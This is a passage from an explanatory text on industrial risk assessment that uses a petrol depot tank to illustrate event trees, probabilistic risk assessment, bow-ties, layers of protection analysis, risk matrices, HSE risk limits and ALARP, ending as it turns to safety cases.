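| Fire with people nearby | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.000015 | 0.00009 |

If every fire with people nearby is fatal, the estimated frequency of a fatal fire at the depot is about once in 67,000 years with independent safeguards, or about once in 11,000 years with the calibration error. Whether either frequency is low enough must be judged separately.

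Event trees need the same care over independence as fault trees. People bring vehicles and tools that can ignite the vapour, so a fire is more likely when somebody is there. Suppose the vapour ignites 0.5 of the time with people nearby and 0.1 of the time without them. The overall chance of ignition is still 0.3, but 0.25 of overflows now end in a fatal fire, instead of 0.15. An event tree can handle this easily, because each branch's probability can depend on the branches before it, but the analyst has to notice the dependence and include it.

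### Combining the diagrams in probabilistic risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment uses fault trees and event trees to estimate the accident risk of a whole system. The analysts list the events that could start an accident and draw an event tree for each, with a branch for every safeguard that might stop it. They use fault trees to calculate how likely each safeguard is to fail, and then add up the frequencies of the paths that end in the same kind of harm.

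At the depot, such an event tree could start with the failure of the level control and have branches for the alarm response and the trip. But the analysts could not simply multiply the probabilities from the two safeguards' fault trees. With the calibration error included, the alarm response fails about 0.105 of the time and the trip about 0.015 of the time. Multiplying these by the 0.1 level control failures a year gives 0.00016 overflows a year, but the right answer is 0.0006. Both fault trees correctly include the calibration error, but multiplying their results treats this one shared error as two unrelated ones, so the analysts have to merge the trees before they calculate anything.

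Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the method its standard definition of risk. They said a risk analysis consists of the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The risk is the complete list of scenarios, each with its probability and a measure of damage. They disliked defining risk as probability times consequence, because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident. A fire that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years and an accident that kills one person every 100 years both average 0.01 deaths a year, but most people would prefer one to the other.

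The first full-scale assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, often called WASH-1400. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began the study, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it in 1975. Earlier attempts to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident had been close to useless. In the mid-1960s, one estimate based on the short operating record could show only that an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another, based partly on judgement, put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 trillion a year.

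Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of nearly 60 experts who drew event trees and fault trees for two reactors. He had warned the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that the result would not be very precise. The published summary presented the result as much more certain, and compared the risk from reactors with the risks from hurricanes and air crashes. The head of the AEC had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as being dealt four of a kind twice at poker.

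The study's critics included members of Congress, and the NRC asked seven experts to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. They could not tell whether the study's figure for a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. Data were missing for many failures, some of the statistics were wrong and the treatment of common-cause failure was inadequate. The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study had found. But the study had ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which would make its figures too high.

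The industry disagreed about the likely direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low. But it also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, so even the study's defenders had largely conceded that it understated its uncertainty.

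In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant, which operators made worse by misreading what was happening. Regulators had worried mainly about large pipe breaks. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, notes that the study was the first to show how much small leaks mattered. It had correctly identified which accidents deserved attention, although nobody could say whether its total was accurate.

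### How far apart separate teams come out

Giving several teams the same plant and comparing their answers tests risk analysis more directly than reviewing a single study. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports such a test from the European project ASSURANCE. Between 1998 and 2001, seven experienced teams from different countries analysed an ammonia storage plant with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline and terminals for ships and trucks.

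All the teams identified the most important accidents, which is better than the HAZOP and FMEA teams did in similar tests. But when six of the teams estimated frequencies for the same 11 accidents, the highest estimate for some accidents was more than 10,000 times the lowest.

Many of the differences had nothing to do with fault trees. For one pipe, one team assumed a length of 10 metres and three others assumed 800 or 900. Another team assumed that ammonia flowed through it for 20 hours a year, while some assumed that it was always in use. The teams had visited the plant only once, and a company's own analysts would probably not make such mistakes. The organisers therefore fixed the pipe lengths, operating hours and number of deliveries, and asked the teams to calculate again. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for four of the accidents:

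| Accident | First round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe breaks at a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Truck comes loose from its unloading arm, or the arm breaks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

When the teams used shared assumptions, their estimates for seven of the 11 accidents were within a factor of 100 of each other. The estimates for the truck's tank moved further apart because one team had raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

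For the unloading arm, one team divided the accident into four causes, including a truck that moves off while still connected. Published failure data existed for only one of these, so the team guessed the rest, and the guesses accounted for most of its estimate. Without this team, the highest estimate would be only 40 times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues treat the team as an outlier and call its estimate exceptionally pessimistic. But trucks do sometimes drive off with the hose attached, and a team that guesses at such a cause may be no further from the truth than one that leaves it out.

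The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were more likely than others. In the first round, all six ranked a burst truck tank as the least likely accident, and four ranked a failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. This agreement is reassuring for a company deciding where to spend its safety budget, but less helpful to a planner deciding where people may live. Five teams produced maps that can be compared, each showing the area where a permanent resident would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being killed by an accident at the plant. Three put the area's average radius between 530 and 565 metres, but the other two put it at 125 and 1,310 metres. These maps came from the first round, and part of the disagreement was about how ammonia spreads rather than how often it escapes.

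Teams also tend to be overconfident in their own figures. In an earlier European exercise on system reliability, each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' results. The error bars in a single analysis may therefore understate how much another competent team's answer would differ.

### Comparing predictions with accident records

Agreement between teams would not prove they were right, so comparing their predictions with what happened would be a better test. This is hard for the accidents that matter most. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. American commercial reactors of the kind it studied have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years, with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. The study's figure implies 0.25 expected core melts in that time and a 22% chance of at least one, so the record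 does not contradict it. But one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent with any true rate from about one in 900 reactor-years to about one in 200,000. Reactors and their operators have also changed a great deal since 1975, partly because of the Three Mile Island accident.

Bartel quotes Robert Budnitz, one of the study's reviewers, as saying 40 years later that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Budnitz is a leading expert on the subject, but accident records alone could not support such a favourable judgement.

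Estimates can also be too pessimistic. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a calculation early in the Apollo programme that gave an unacceptably low chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. The result discouraged NASA so much that it largely gave up quantified risk analysis until after the Challenger space shuttle accident in 1986. Apollo later landed six of the seven crews it sent to land on the Moon, and all seven returned safely.

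The calculation would be easier to check for fuel depots. A company with 500 tanks like the one in the example should expect three overflows in ten years if the rate is 0.0006 per tank per year, but only one in 20 years if it is 0.0001. Ten years of accurate records would give the company a fair idea of which rate was closer. A company with one tank could learn almost nothing from its own overflows, but it could still test parts of the calculation, for instance by recording how often the alarm fails its annual test or how long operators take to close the valve.

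### What the calculated frequency takes for granted

The tree for an overflow omits other top events, such as petrol leaking through a corroded tank floor, so 0.00009 is the frequency of one kind of fatal fire, not of all fatal accidents at the depot. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category for everything the analysts had not thought of, and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet.

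This idea is sensible, but it requires a lot of operating experience. If a tank has stood for 50 years without an accident of an unlisted kind, the owner can be fairly confident only that such accidents happen less than once in about 17 years. To show that they are as rare as the fatal fire, the owner would need more than 30,000 years of accident-free operation, added up across many similar tanks. In a later survey of the field, Garrick still named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

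The failure data may come from plants with quite different working conditions. An analyst might take the 0.08 for a slow operator from a published table, although the operators in the table may have had fewer alarms or more colleagues on shift. In the ammonia project, some teams took different failure rates from the same source because they disagreed about which entry fitted the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has complained that nuclear risk assessments assume that workers make far fewer mistakes than they actually do.

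The tree's logic also has to match how people actually run the depot. Boeing told the Minuteman analysts to start from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated", and many fault trees rest on the same unstated assumption. If technicians leave the trip switched off for 5% of the year, it will fail about 6% of the time instead of 1%, and the overflow frequency will rise from 0.0006 to 0.0011. The arithmetic would not reveal that the trip had been left off, or that a second common cause, such as a power cut, could disable the alarm and the trip together.

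Lewis and colleagues accepted that no fault tree or event tree can be complete. They thought it mattered whether the analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. The tree is little help here because it doesn't include what they left out. The analysts would have to cite other evidence, such as the HAZOP records, the maintenance logs and the histories of similar tanks, and explain why it was good enough.

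## Checking safeguards with bow-ties and layers of protection analysis

People who work at a fuel depot need to know which safeguards are supposed to prevent a fire and whether those safeguards are working today. Few of them would ever read the depot's fault tree, but a bow-tie can show them this on a single page. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) uses simple arithmetic to check whether the safeguards are enough.

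### How to draw a bow-tie

The team writes the top event in the middle of the page. On the left they list the threats, each of which could cause the top event, and on the right its possible consequences. They then mark the safeguards, which they call barriers, along the lines that join them. CCPS and EI's *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from two professional bodies for chemical and energy engineers, gives the diagram eight elements:

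| Element | At the tank |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Petrol stored in the tank |
| Top event | Petrol overflows |
| Threats | Level control fails to stop a fill; somebody sends a delivery to the wrong tank |
| Preventive barriers | Alarm and operator's response; automatic trip |
| Consequences | Fire or explosion kills people nearby; petrol pollutes the groundwater |
| Mitigating barriers | Gas detectors that shut off the supply pump; a wall around the tank to hold spilled petrol |
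| Degradation factors, which weaken a barrier | A technician leaves the trip switched off, or calibrates its sensor wrongly |
| Degradation controls, which protect a barrier | A second technician checks the work |

A safeguard may be a barrier on one path and not on another. The level control is a barrier against a misdirected delivery, but not against its own failure. The wall is a barrier against pollution only. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), British guidance written after a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield depot in 2005, notes that such a wall does not stop a vapour cloud from forming. The gas detectors are therefore the only mitigating barrier on the path from an overflow to a fatal explosion, and the guidance warns that such detectors have not been very reliable.

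### Where the method came from

Most accounts trace the bow-tie to notes for a lecture that ICI, the company where HAZOP began, gave at the University of Queensland in 1979. IChemE's *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history by Mark Latham, who worked at ICI, says instead that the notes came from an ICI course on hazard analysis and that university staff received them only in 2007. A former colleague remembered David Gill of ICI presenting the bow-tie on that course in 1975. Memories collected about 40 years later are not conclusive, but they explain how an Australian university came to be associated with the bow-tie.

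According to The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*, the method was not widespread before 1988. That year, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that there was far too little understanding of hazards and their risks. Shell then made the bow-tie its company standard, and many other companies followed. Shell may have chosen it because Gill and a colleague had shown it to Shell staff in the Netherlands in 1991.

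*Bow-Tie Diagram*, guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD), says that the oil and gas industry first developed the technique for safety cases. The ICI recollections contradict this, but the mistake is understandable because bow-ties became common offshore at about the same time as safety cases, which Britain made compulsory there in 1992.

### What a bow-tie is good for

A bow-tie is most useful once a plant is running. Each barrier can have a named owner who tracks its condition, and anyone can see which paths have too few barriers. In a conference paper also called *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) recommend colouring each barrier by its current condition. In one oil company's scheme, green means that a barrier is working, white means that nobody has current information about it, and black means that somebody has switched it off.

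If the trip is waiting for a spare part and the gas detectors have missed their last test, the trip is black and the detectors are white. A manager can see at once that an operator's response to an alarm is the only barrier known to be working between a failed level control and a fatal explosion, and must decide whether to stop filling the tank until the trip is back in service. The depot's fault tree contains most of the same safeguards, but it gives their average reliability over a year, not their current condition.

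CCPS and EI acknowledge that the bow-tie is not a method for finding hazards. The team takes the threats from a HAZOP or a similar study, so the diagram will usually omit any threat that study missed. A bow-tie could easily include the out-of-date level reading that an STPA might reveal, but the team would not discover it by drawing one.

### What the diagram hides

A bow-tie looks like a fault tree joined to an event tree, but it usually shows no logic gates. The reader has to understand that any one threat can cause the top event, but only if every barrier on its path fails. CCPS and EI consider the gates unnecessary for most users. Without them, however, a bow-tie is a poor way to show combinations of failures.

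For example, the calibration error behind 83% of overflows in the fault tree would be listed on a bow-tie as two unconnected degradation factors, one under the alarm and one under the trip. The path would still appear to have two barriers.

People also tend to draw too many barriers. Johnson and colleagues reproduce a drilling contractor's bow-tie for keeping an oil well under control, which has 20 preventive barriers and 32 mitigating ones. They warn that such a diagram can convince managers that an accident is impossible. Many supposed barriers are activities such as training, audits and maintenance, which keep barriers working but cannot themselves stop petrol from overflowing.

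Their remedy is to count something as a barrier only if it is effective, meaning it can stop the threat completely, independent of the other barriers on the path, and auditable, meaning somebody can check that it still works. A barrier that has to act must also include some means of detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it, so a level sensor alone does not qualify. These rules typically leave one to five barriers on each threat's path.

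### Inconsistent definitions and thin evidence

Not everyone follows these rules. De Ruijter and Guldenmund (2016) reviewed the literature in *The bowtie method* and found no consistent approach. Some bow-ties are fault trees and event trees with barriers added, which analysts use to calculate risk. Others are simple pictures for explaining risk to an audience. De Ruijter and Guldenmund would keep both kinds and have people state which one they are using. This would help, but two simple pictures can still differ in what they count as a barrier, so readers also need to know which definition the team used.

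There is also little evidence that bow-ties prevent accidents. CCPS and EI say that they have the "potential to significantly improve process safety", but this is not a measured effect. Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis how to guide* (2024) describes a study of nine incidents in an intensive care unit. Bow-ties revealed 52 missing but feasible barriers for moving patients around the hospital, 15 for breathing tubes that came out by accident and 12 for communication. These counts show that the method finds many possible improvements, but not that fewer patients came to harm afterwards. Better evidence would be hard to get for major industrial accidents, which are too rare for most companies to compare their numbers before and after adopting bow-ties.

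### How LOPA works

A bow-tie with two barriers on a path does not show whether two are enough. Analysts can use LOPA to check this without building a full fault tree. The analyst takes one cause of the accident, called the initiating event, and estimates how often it happens. They multiply this frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed, and by the probability of any other conditions the accident requires, such as ignition. They repeat this for every other initiating event, add up the results and compare the total with a target.

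The arithmetic is the same as for a simple fault tree, so most of the skill is in deciding what counts as a layer. The Buncefield guidance uses the same three tests as Johnson and colleagues: a layer must be effective, independent and auditable. In the simplest form of LOPA, two safeguards that share a sensor, an operator or a valve count as one layer. A layer also cannot depend on whatever failed in the initiating event, so if the tank's gauge has stuck, an alarm that uses the same gauge does not count as a layer.

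The guidance also limits how reliable companies can claim a layer is. They must assume that an alarm working through the ordinary control system fails at least 1 time in 10. The same limit applies to an automatic trip unless it meets the industry's standard for safety instruments. These limits stop companies from claiming very low failure rates that nobody has designed or managed the equipment to achieve.

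### Whether the tank passes

Suppose the depot's target is no more than one fatal fire from an overflow in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. Using the same failure figures as before, with 0.15 of overflows ending in a fatal fire, and considering only failures of the level control, the result depends on what the analyst is allowed to count:

| What counts | Calculation | Fatal fires a year | Meets the target? |
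|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and trip as separate layers | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.15 | 0.000015 | Yes |
| Trip only | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.15 | 0.00015 | No |
| Both, but the trip does not meet the standard | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.15 | 0.00015 | No |

Under the strict rule, the alarm and the trip are not separate safeguards. Even if each has its own sensor, the operator and the trip both stop the petrol by closing the same inlet valve, so neither safeguard works if that valve sticks open. The tank therefore does not meet the target. The tank's fault tree included the calibration error but left out the shared valve, and its figure of 0.00009 fatal fires a year would have narrowly met the target.

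Counting only the trip is cautious, because the chance of both safeguards failing together cannot exceed 1 in 100 if that figure covers everything that can stop the trip from working. An analyst who thinks this too harsh can do a more detailed LOPA, in which the layers need only be independent enough, but should then, according to the guidance, support it with methods such as FMEA and fault trees. The depot could also fix the problem by giving the trip its own valve or by halving the trip's chance of failure. Halving it would bring the result down to 0.000075, even without counting the alarm.

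The risk is even higher if the level control closes that same valve at the end of each fill. A stuck valve would then start the overflow and disable both safeguards, so it needs a separate calculation that counts no layers of protection. If the valve sticks open during a fill once in 100 years, this cause alone would lead to a fatal fire about once in 670 years, 15 times as often as the target allows.

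Real LOPA studies have had trouble following the same rules. After Buncefield, HSE obtained 15 LOPA studies of overfilling from companies that stored petrol and similar liquids. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail. Most used some data that were inappropriate or very uncertain, and some inconsistently treated safeguards that depended on the initiating event. Some also divided an initiating event into several errors and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent, which could make the event look much too rare. One study used a target of one in a million without defining the risk it applied to.

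Chambers and colleagues worked only from the companies' documents, so some apparent mistakes may have had good explanations. They also noted that consultants had done most of the studies and had generally recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling. The studies may therefore have led to sensible decisions even where the numbers were weak.

### Whether a bow-tie with evidence could replace a safety case

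Haydock and de Ruijter (2017), in *Structure Critical Risk, Incident and Audit Data on Bowtie Barriers*, propose attaching audit results and incident data to each barrier in a bow-tie. Both worked for CGE Risk Management Solutions, which sold bow-tie software, but the idea is good. At the depot, the trip would be linked to its test results, and the alarm to records of how quickly operators had closed the valve in drills. With a LOPA for each path, a reader could follow every threat through its barriers to a frequency and see the evidence at each step.

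This comes close to an argument that the tank is safe. It may even be better than many safety cases in one respect, because operators might look at it every week, whereas ONR's recent reset suggests that many nuclear safety cases exist mainly to satisfy the regulator. Somebody would have to keep it up to date, because, as Johnson and colleagues warn, a barrier on a computerised bow-tie can appear healthy based on data entered months or years ago. A neglected safety case has the same problem.

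Perfect test records for the alarm and the trip would not show that the two fail independently. Somebody also has to compare the barriers, look for connections like the shared valve, and explain why there are no others. A bow-tie also doesn't include a way to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, as MOD's guidance points out. LOPA partly fills this gap, but somebody still has to justify the target and the failure rates.

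The other gap is anything the diagram leaves out. Before Buncefield, engineers would probably have expected an overflowing petrol tank to cause a fire that killed at most one person on the site. About 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed there before the vapour exploded, and under the guidance, companies should now assume that anyone within 250 metres would die unless they were in a building designed to withstand such an explosion. In 2004, a depot's bow-tie could have had recent evidence for every barrier and still omitted the explosion. A safety case from 2004 would probably have missed it too, but whoever wrote it should have had to explain why they thought a fire was the worst that could happen, and a reviewer could have challenged that explanation.

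## Judging whether a risk is acceptable

The petrol tank could pass or fail its layers of protection analysis only because the depot had set a target, and nobody explained where that target came from. Companies and regulators have several ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Some rate each risk on a grid, and others compare it with a numerical limit. Under British law, companies must also consider whether reducing the risk further would be worth the trouble. These techniques come closest to a safety case's conclusion because they end with a judgement about whether the risk is acceptable.

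### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The team finds the cell that fits a risk and reads off its rating. A small matrix for financial losses at the depot might look like this:

| Likelihood | Minor loss (under £100,000) | Serious loss (£100,000 to £1 million) | Major loss (£1 million to £10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.1 to 1 times a year) | Medium | High | High |
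| Possible (0.01 to 0.1 times a year) | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely (under 0.01 times a year) | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose a pump leaks 0.12 times a year and each leak costs the depot £110,000, while a corroded pipe leaks 0.09 times a year and each leak costs £900,000. The pump gets a high rating and the pipe a medium one. A manager who follows the ratings will deal with the pump first, even though its expected loss is £13,200 a year and the pipe's is £81,000.

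A higher rating in a risk matrix does not always mean a bigger risk, though many people assume it does, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) notes. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that there are limits to how far ratings can match the size of risks. For example, the "possible, serious" and "likely, serious" cells meet at 0.1 accidents a year. Along that boundary, the cost of an accident rises from £100,000 to £1 million, so the expected loss rises from £10,000 to £100,000 a year. A risk just below the boundary with an accident cost near £1 million therefore gets a lower rating than a risk just above it with an accident cost near £100,000, even though its expected loss is almost ten times as large. Moving the boundary would not help, because expected loss changes along the edge of every cell.

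Cox therefore set a more modest condition, that every risk with the top rating should be bigger than every risk with the bottom rating. To meet it, no high cell can share an edge with a low one. If the scales start at zero, the lowest row and the first column can't contain high cells either, because every cell there includes risks with almost no expected loss. Every high risk in the depot's matrix has an expected loss of at least £10,000 a year, and no low risk has more than that. The matrix therefore meets Cox's condition, but it still ranks the pump above the pipe.

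Cox also thought that a small change in a risk should never move it straight from low to high, and that risks of about the same size should share a rating where possible. A matrix can meet all these conditions only if every cell in the bottom row and the first column has the lowest rating. A company using such a matrix would have to give the lowest rating to the worst disaster on its scale if that disaster was unlikely enough to fall in the bottom row.

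The same problem arises with any measure of risk that changes along the edge of a cell, including one that gives disasters more weight than expected loss does. The errors also tend to matter most where people use matrices most. Cox warned that the ratings can be worse than random when frequent accidents are mild and rare ones severe, which is the usual pattern at industrial sites. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

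Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, acknowledges many of these limitations but argues that matrices prompt useful discussion, keep workshops on track and focus managers on the most important risks. Only the third benefit depends on accurate ratings.

Researchers have only recently tested how well people understand risk matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve their Use* describes two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. A matrix was not always better than plain text. Labelling the categories with numbers in proportion to their real sizes helped. If each category is five times the last, for instance, the labels would be 1, 5 and 25 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

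The Winton Centre at Cambridge designed a matrix whose cells get larger as the risk increases. The British government used the same shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. The centre's paper *Which risk should I fix?* reports that people who used this matrix got 11 of 18 questions right. If each question was a choice between two risks, they would have got about 9 right by guessing.

### Limits on individual risk

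A numerical limit avoids the problems of the grid, but somebody has to choose the number. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from such stations was tolerable. As HSE later recounted, he thought that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE published its first version in 1988 and set out a general one for all industries in 2001, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*:

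| One person's risk of death a year | HSE's category |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, apart from exceptional cases |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable, if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

These figures are still current. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework to new web pages and had no plans to change its principles.

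HSE's limits apply to a person's risk of death, but the tank's fault tree and event tree gave the frequency of a fire. If a worker spends a tenth of the year near the tank and 30% of overflows ignite, the worker's risk of dying in an overflow fire is about 1 in 330,000 a year if the safeguards are independent, or 1 in 56,000 if the calculation includes the calibration error that disables both. Both versions of the tank are therefore in HSE's middle category. The limits also cover everything that could kill the worker on the job, so a company that wants a limit for one kind of accident has to decide how much of the total to assign to it.

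HSE says that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit for workers. HSE derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control. It calls them guidelines for people to interpret with common sense, but the safety consultants Burnup and Smith say that industry widely uses them to set the boundaries between categories.

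Authorities can also act on a risk that is well within the limits. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, but HSE took firm action because some of the victims were tenants whose landlords had skipped cheap safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing adventure activities, although the historical risk was low.

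Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. A risk of 1 in 50,000 a year is within the limit for people who already live beside a chemical plant, but HSE would normally advise against building new houses there. Refusing permission for a house costs much less than making an existing plant safer.

### Frequency-number curves

A limit on individual risk does not distinguish between 100 people dying one at a time and 100 people dying together. Analysts can show the difference with a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people against N. Suppose analysts expect a site to have a fire that kills one person once in 1,000 years, a fire that kills 10 once in 5,000 years, and an explosion that kills 60 once in 20,000 years. The curve starts at 0.00125 a year for N = 1, falls to 0.00025 for N from 2 to 10, and then to 0.00005 for N from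 11 to 60.

HSE proposes that an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The example site would meet this criterion. The figure comes from a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the study, and ministers decided the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

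HSE's criterion sets a limit for only one number of deaths, so an analyst has to decide how to extend it to others. If the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years and one that kills a single person every 100 years are both exactly at the limit. If it is inversely proportional to the square of the number, the first accident is twice as frequent as the limit allows and the second is well within it. The choice between these rules depends on how much worse people think it is for 100 people to die at once than in separate accidents, not on engineering facts.

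### ALARP and gross disproportion

British law requires employers to stay within limits on risk and also to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same thing as ALARP. In a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, the Court of Appeal said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer can reject a safety measure only by showing that these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

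The employer therefore has to justify not acting, and may have to take a measure whose cost exceeds its benefit in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Inspectors usually compare a site's safeguards with recognised good practice instead of doing the calculation. They work from first principles when the technology is new or good practice alone is not enough to decide.

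Suppose the depot's safeguards are independent and a trip ten times as reliable would cost £50,000 over 20 years. The new trip would cut fatal fires from 0.000015 to 0.0000015 a year, preventing 0.00027 of a fire over that time. If each fire would kill one person and the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £540. The cost is more than 90 times as much, so the company could probably reject the new trip. But if the overflow would cause an explosion that killed 50 people, the benefit would be £27,000 and the cost less than twice that. The company would then struggle to call the cost grossly disproportionate, even though the frequency is the same.

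Nobody has fixed the ratio of cost to benefit at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider, and says only that the ratio can be higher when the risk is higher.

Some critics want to drop the gross disproportion test. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called it an "unjustified gloss" on the law. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. It also recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. Nail (2025) welcomed this change in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed the change to the taskforce.

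The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, and to have experts clarify the categories of risk by June 2026. By the end of September, some of the work on defining risk was more than 90 days late, according to an assessment reported in Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026).

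### The verdict on the tank

Suppose the depot now adopts a limit of 0.00005 fatal fires a year from overflows, or one in 20,000 years. The limit is purely illustrative and is not one of HSE's figures. Whether the tank passes depends on what the analyst assumes about the calibration error:

| Chance that a calibration error has disabled both safeguards | Fatal fires a year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
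| None, so the safeguards are independent | 0.000015 | Pass |
| 0.001, from the rule of thumb that 10% of the trip's failures are shared | 0.00003 | Pass |
| 0.005 | 0.00009 | Fail |

The verdict on whether the risk is acceptable changes when the chance of a calibration error reaches about 1 in 430. Few depots could tell from their own records whether the true chance was 1 in 200 or 1 in 1,000, so most would have to assume a figure. A reviewer who saw only the final number would not know that the verdict depended on that assumption.

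The limit matters just as much. Under the depot's earlier target of 0.0001, the tank would pass in all three cases. The tank is equally dangerous under either limit, but somebody has decided to accept less risk, and the workers and neighbours might reasonably want to know who decided and why.

Even the most favourable result is only about a third of the limit. In the European study of an ammonia plant, experienced teams' estimates for the same accident could still differ by a factor of more than 40 after the teams had agreed on the basic facts. The estimate of 0.000015 could easily be too high or too low by more than a factor of three. If it is right, the company still has to show why it rejected further measures, such as giving the trip its own valve.

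### The case for relying on the number

A supporter of numerical limits could accept all of this and still prefer them to a written argument. An analyst who gives a number makes a claim that others can check. If the limit is set in advance, the company cannot adjust its idea of "safe enough" to fit the plant it has already built. In a long document, a skilled writer can make a weak design sound reassuring, and writing the document can become a ritual, as ONR's reset of nuclear safety cases suggests.

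Fixed limits are also predictable. Britain has a pass-or-fail test for how many people live around a proposed nuclear plant, and Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) says that developers at least know what is required. The law firm also describes deciding what risk is acceptable as inherently political and philosophical. An agreed limit settles that question openly, which is an advantage over leaving each company to argue for its own limit.

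However, limits can become a ritual, just as safety cases can, if people stop asking what they are for. According to the government, ONR's guidance set a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, less than 1% of what the average person in Britain receives from all sources. The government says this led regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

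The supporters are right when a careful estimate is far from the agreed limit. If the estimate is well above the limit, the company should not operate the plant as it stands, however well it argues that the plant is safe. If the estimate is thousands of times below the limit, ordinary errors in the data will not change the conclusion, and the main worry is that the analysts have left out an important kind of accident.

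The tank is a harder case because its margin is so small. Besides giving a figure, the depot would have to explain why a calibration error is as rare as it claims, what happens if the shared valve sticks, and why it has not bought a second valve.

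## How a safety case is built from risk-assessment results

The depot would put its explanations about the calibration error and the shared valve in a safety case. Real safety cases often lack such explanations. Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York, had reviewed a number of safety cases when he wrote *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003). He complained that their writers present a great deal of evidence, sometimes hundreds of pages of fault trees or FMEA tables, but do little to explain how it bears on the safety objectives. He found that readers often had to guess at the argument.

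### What a fault tree leaves unexplained

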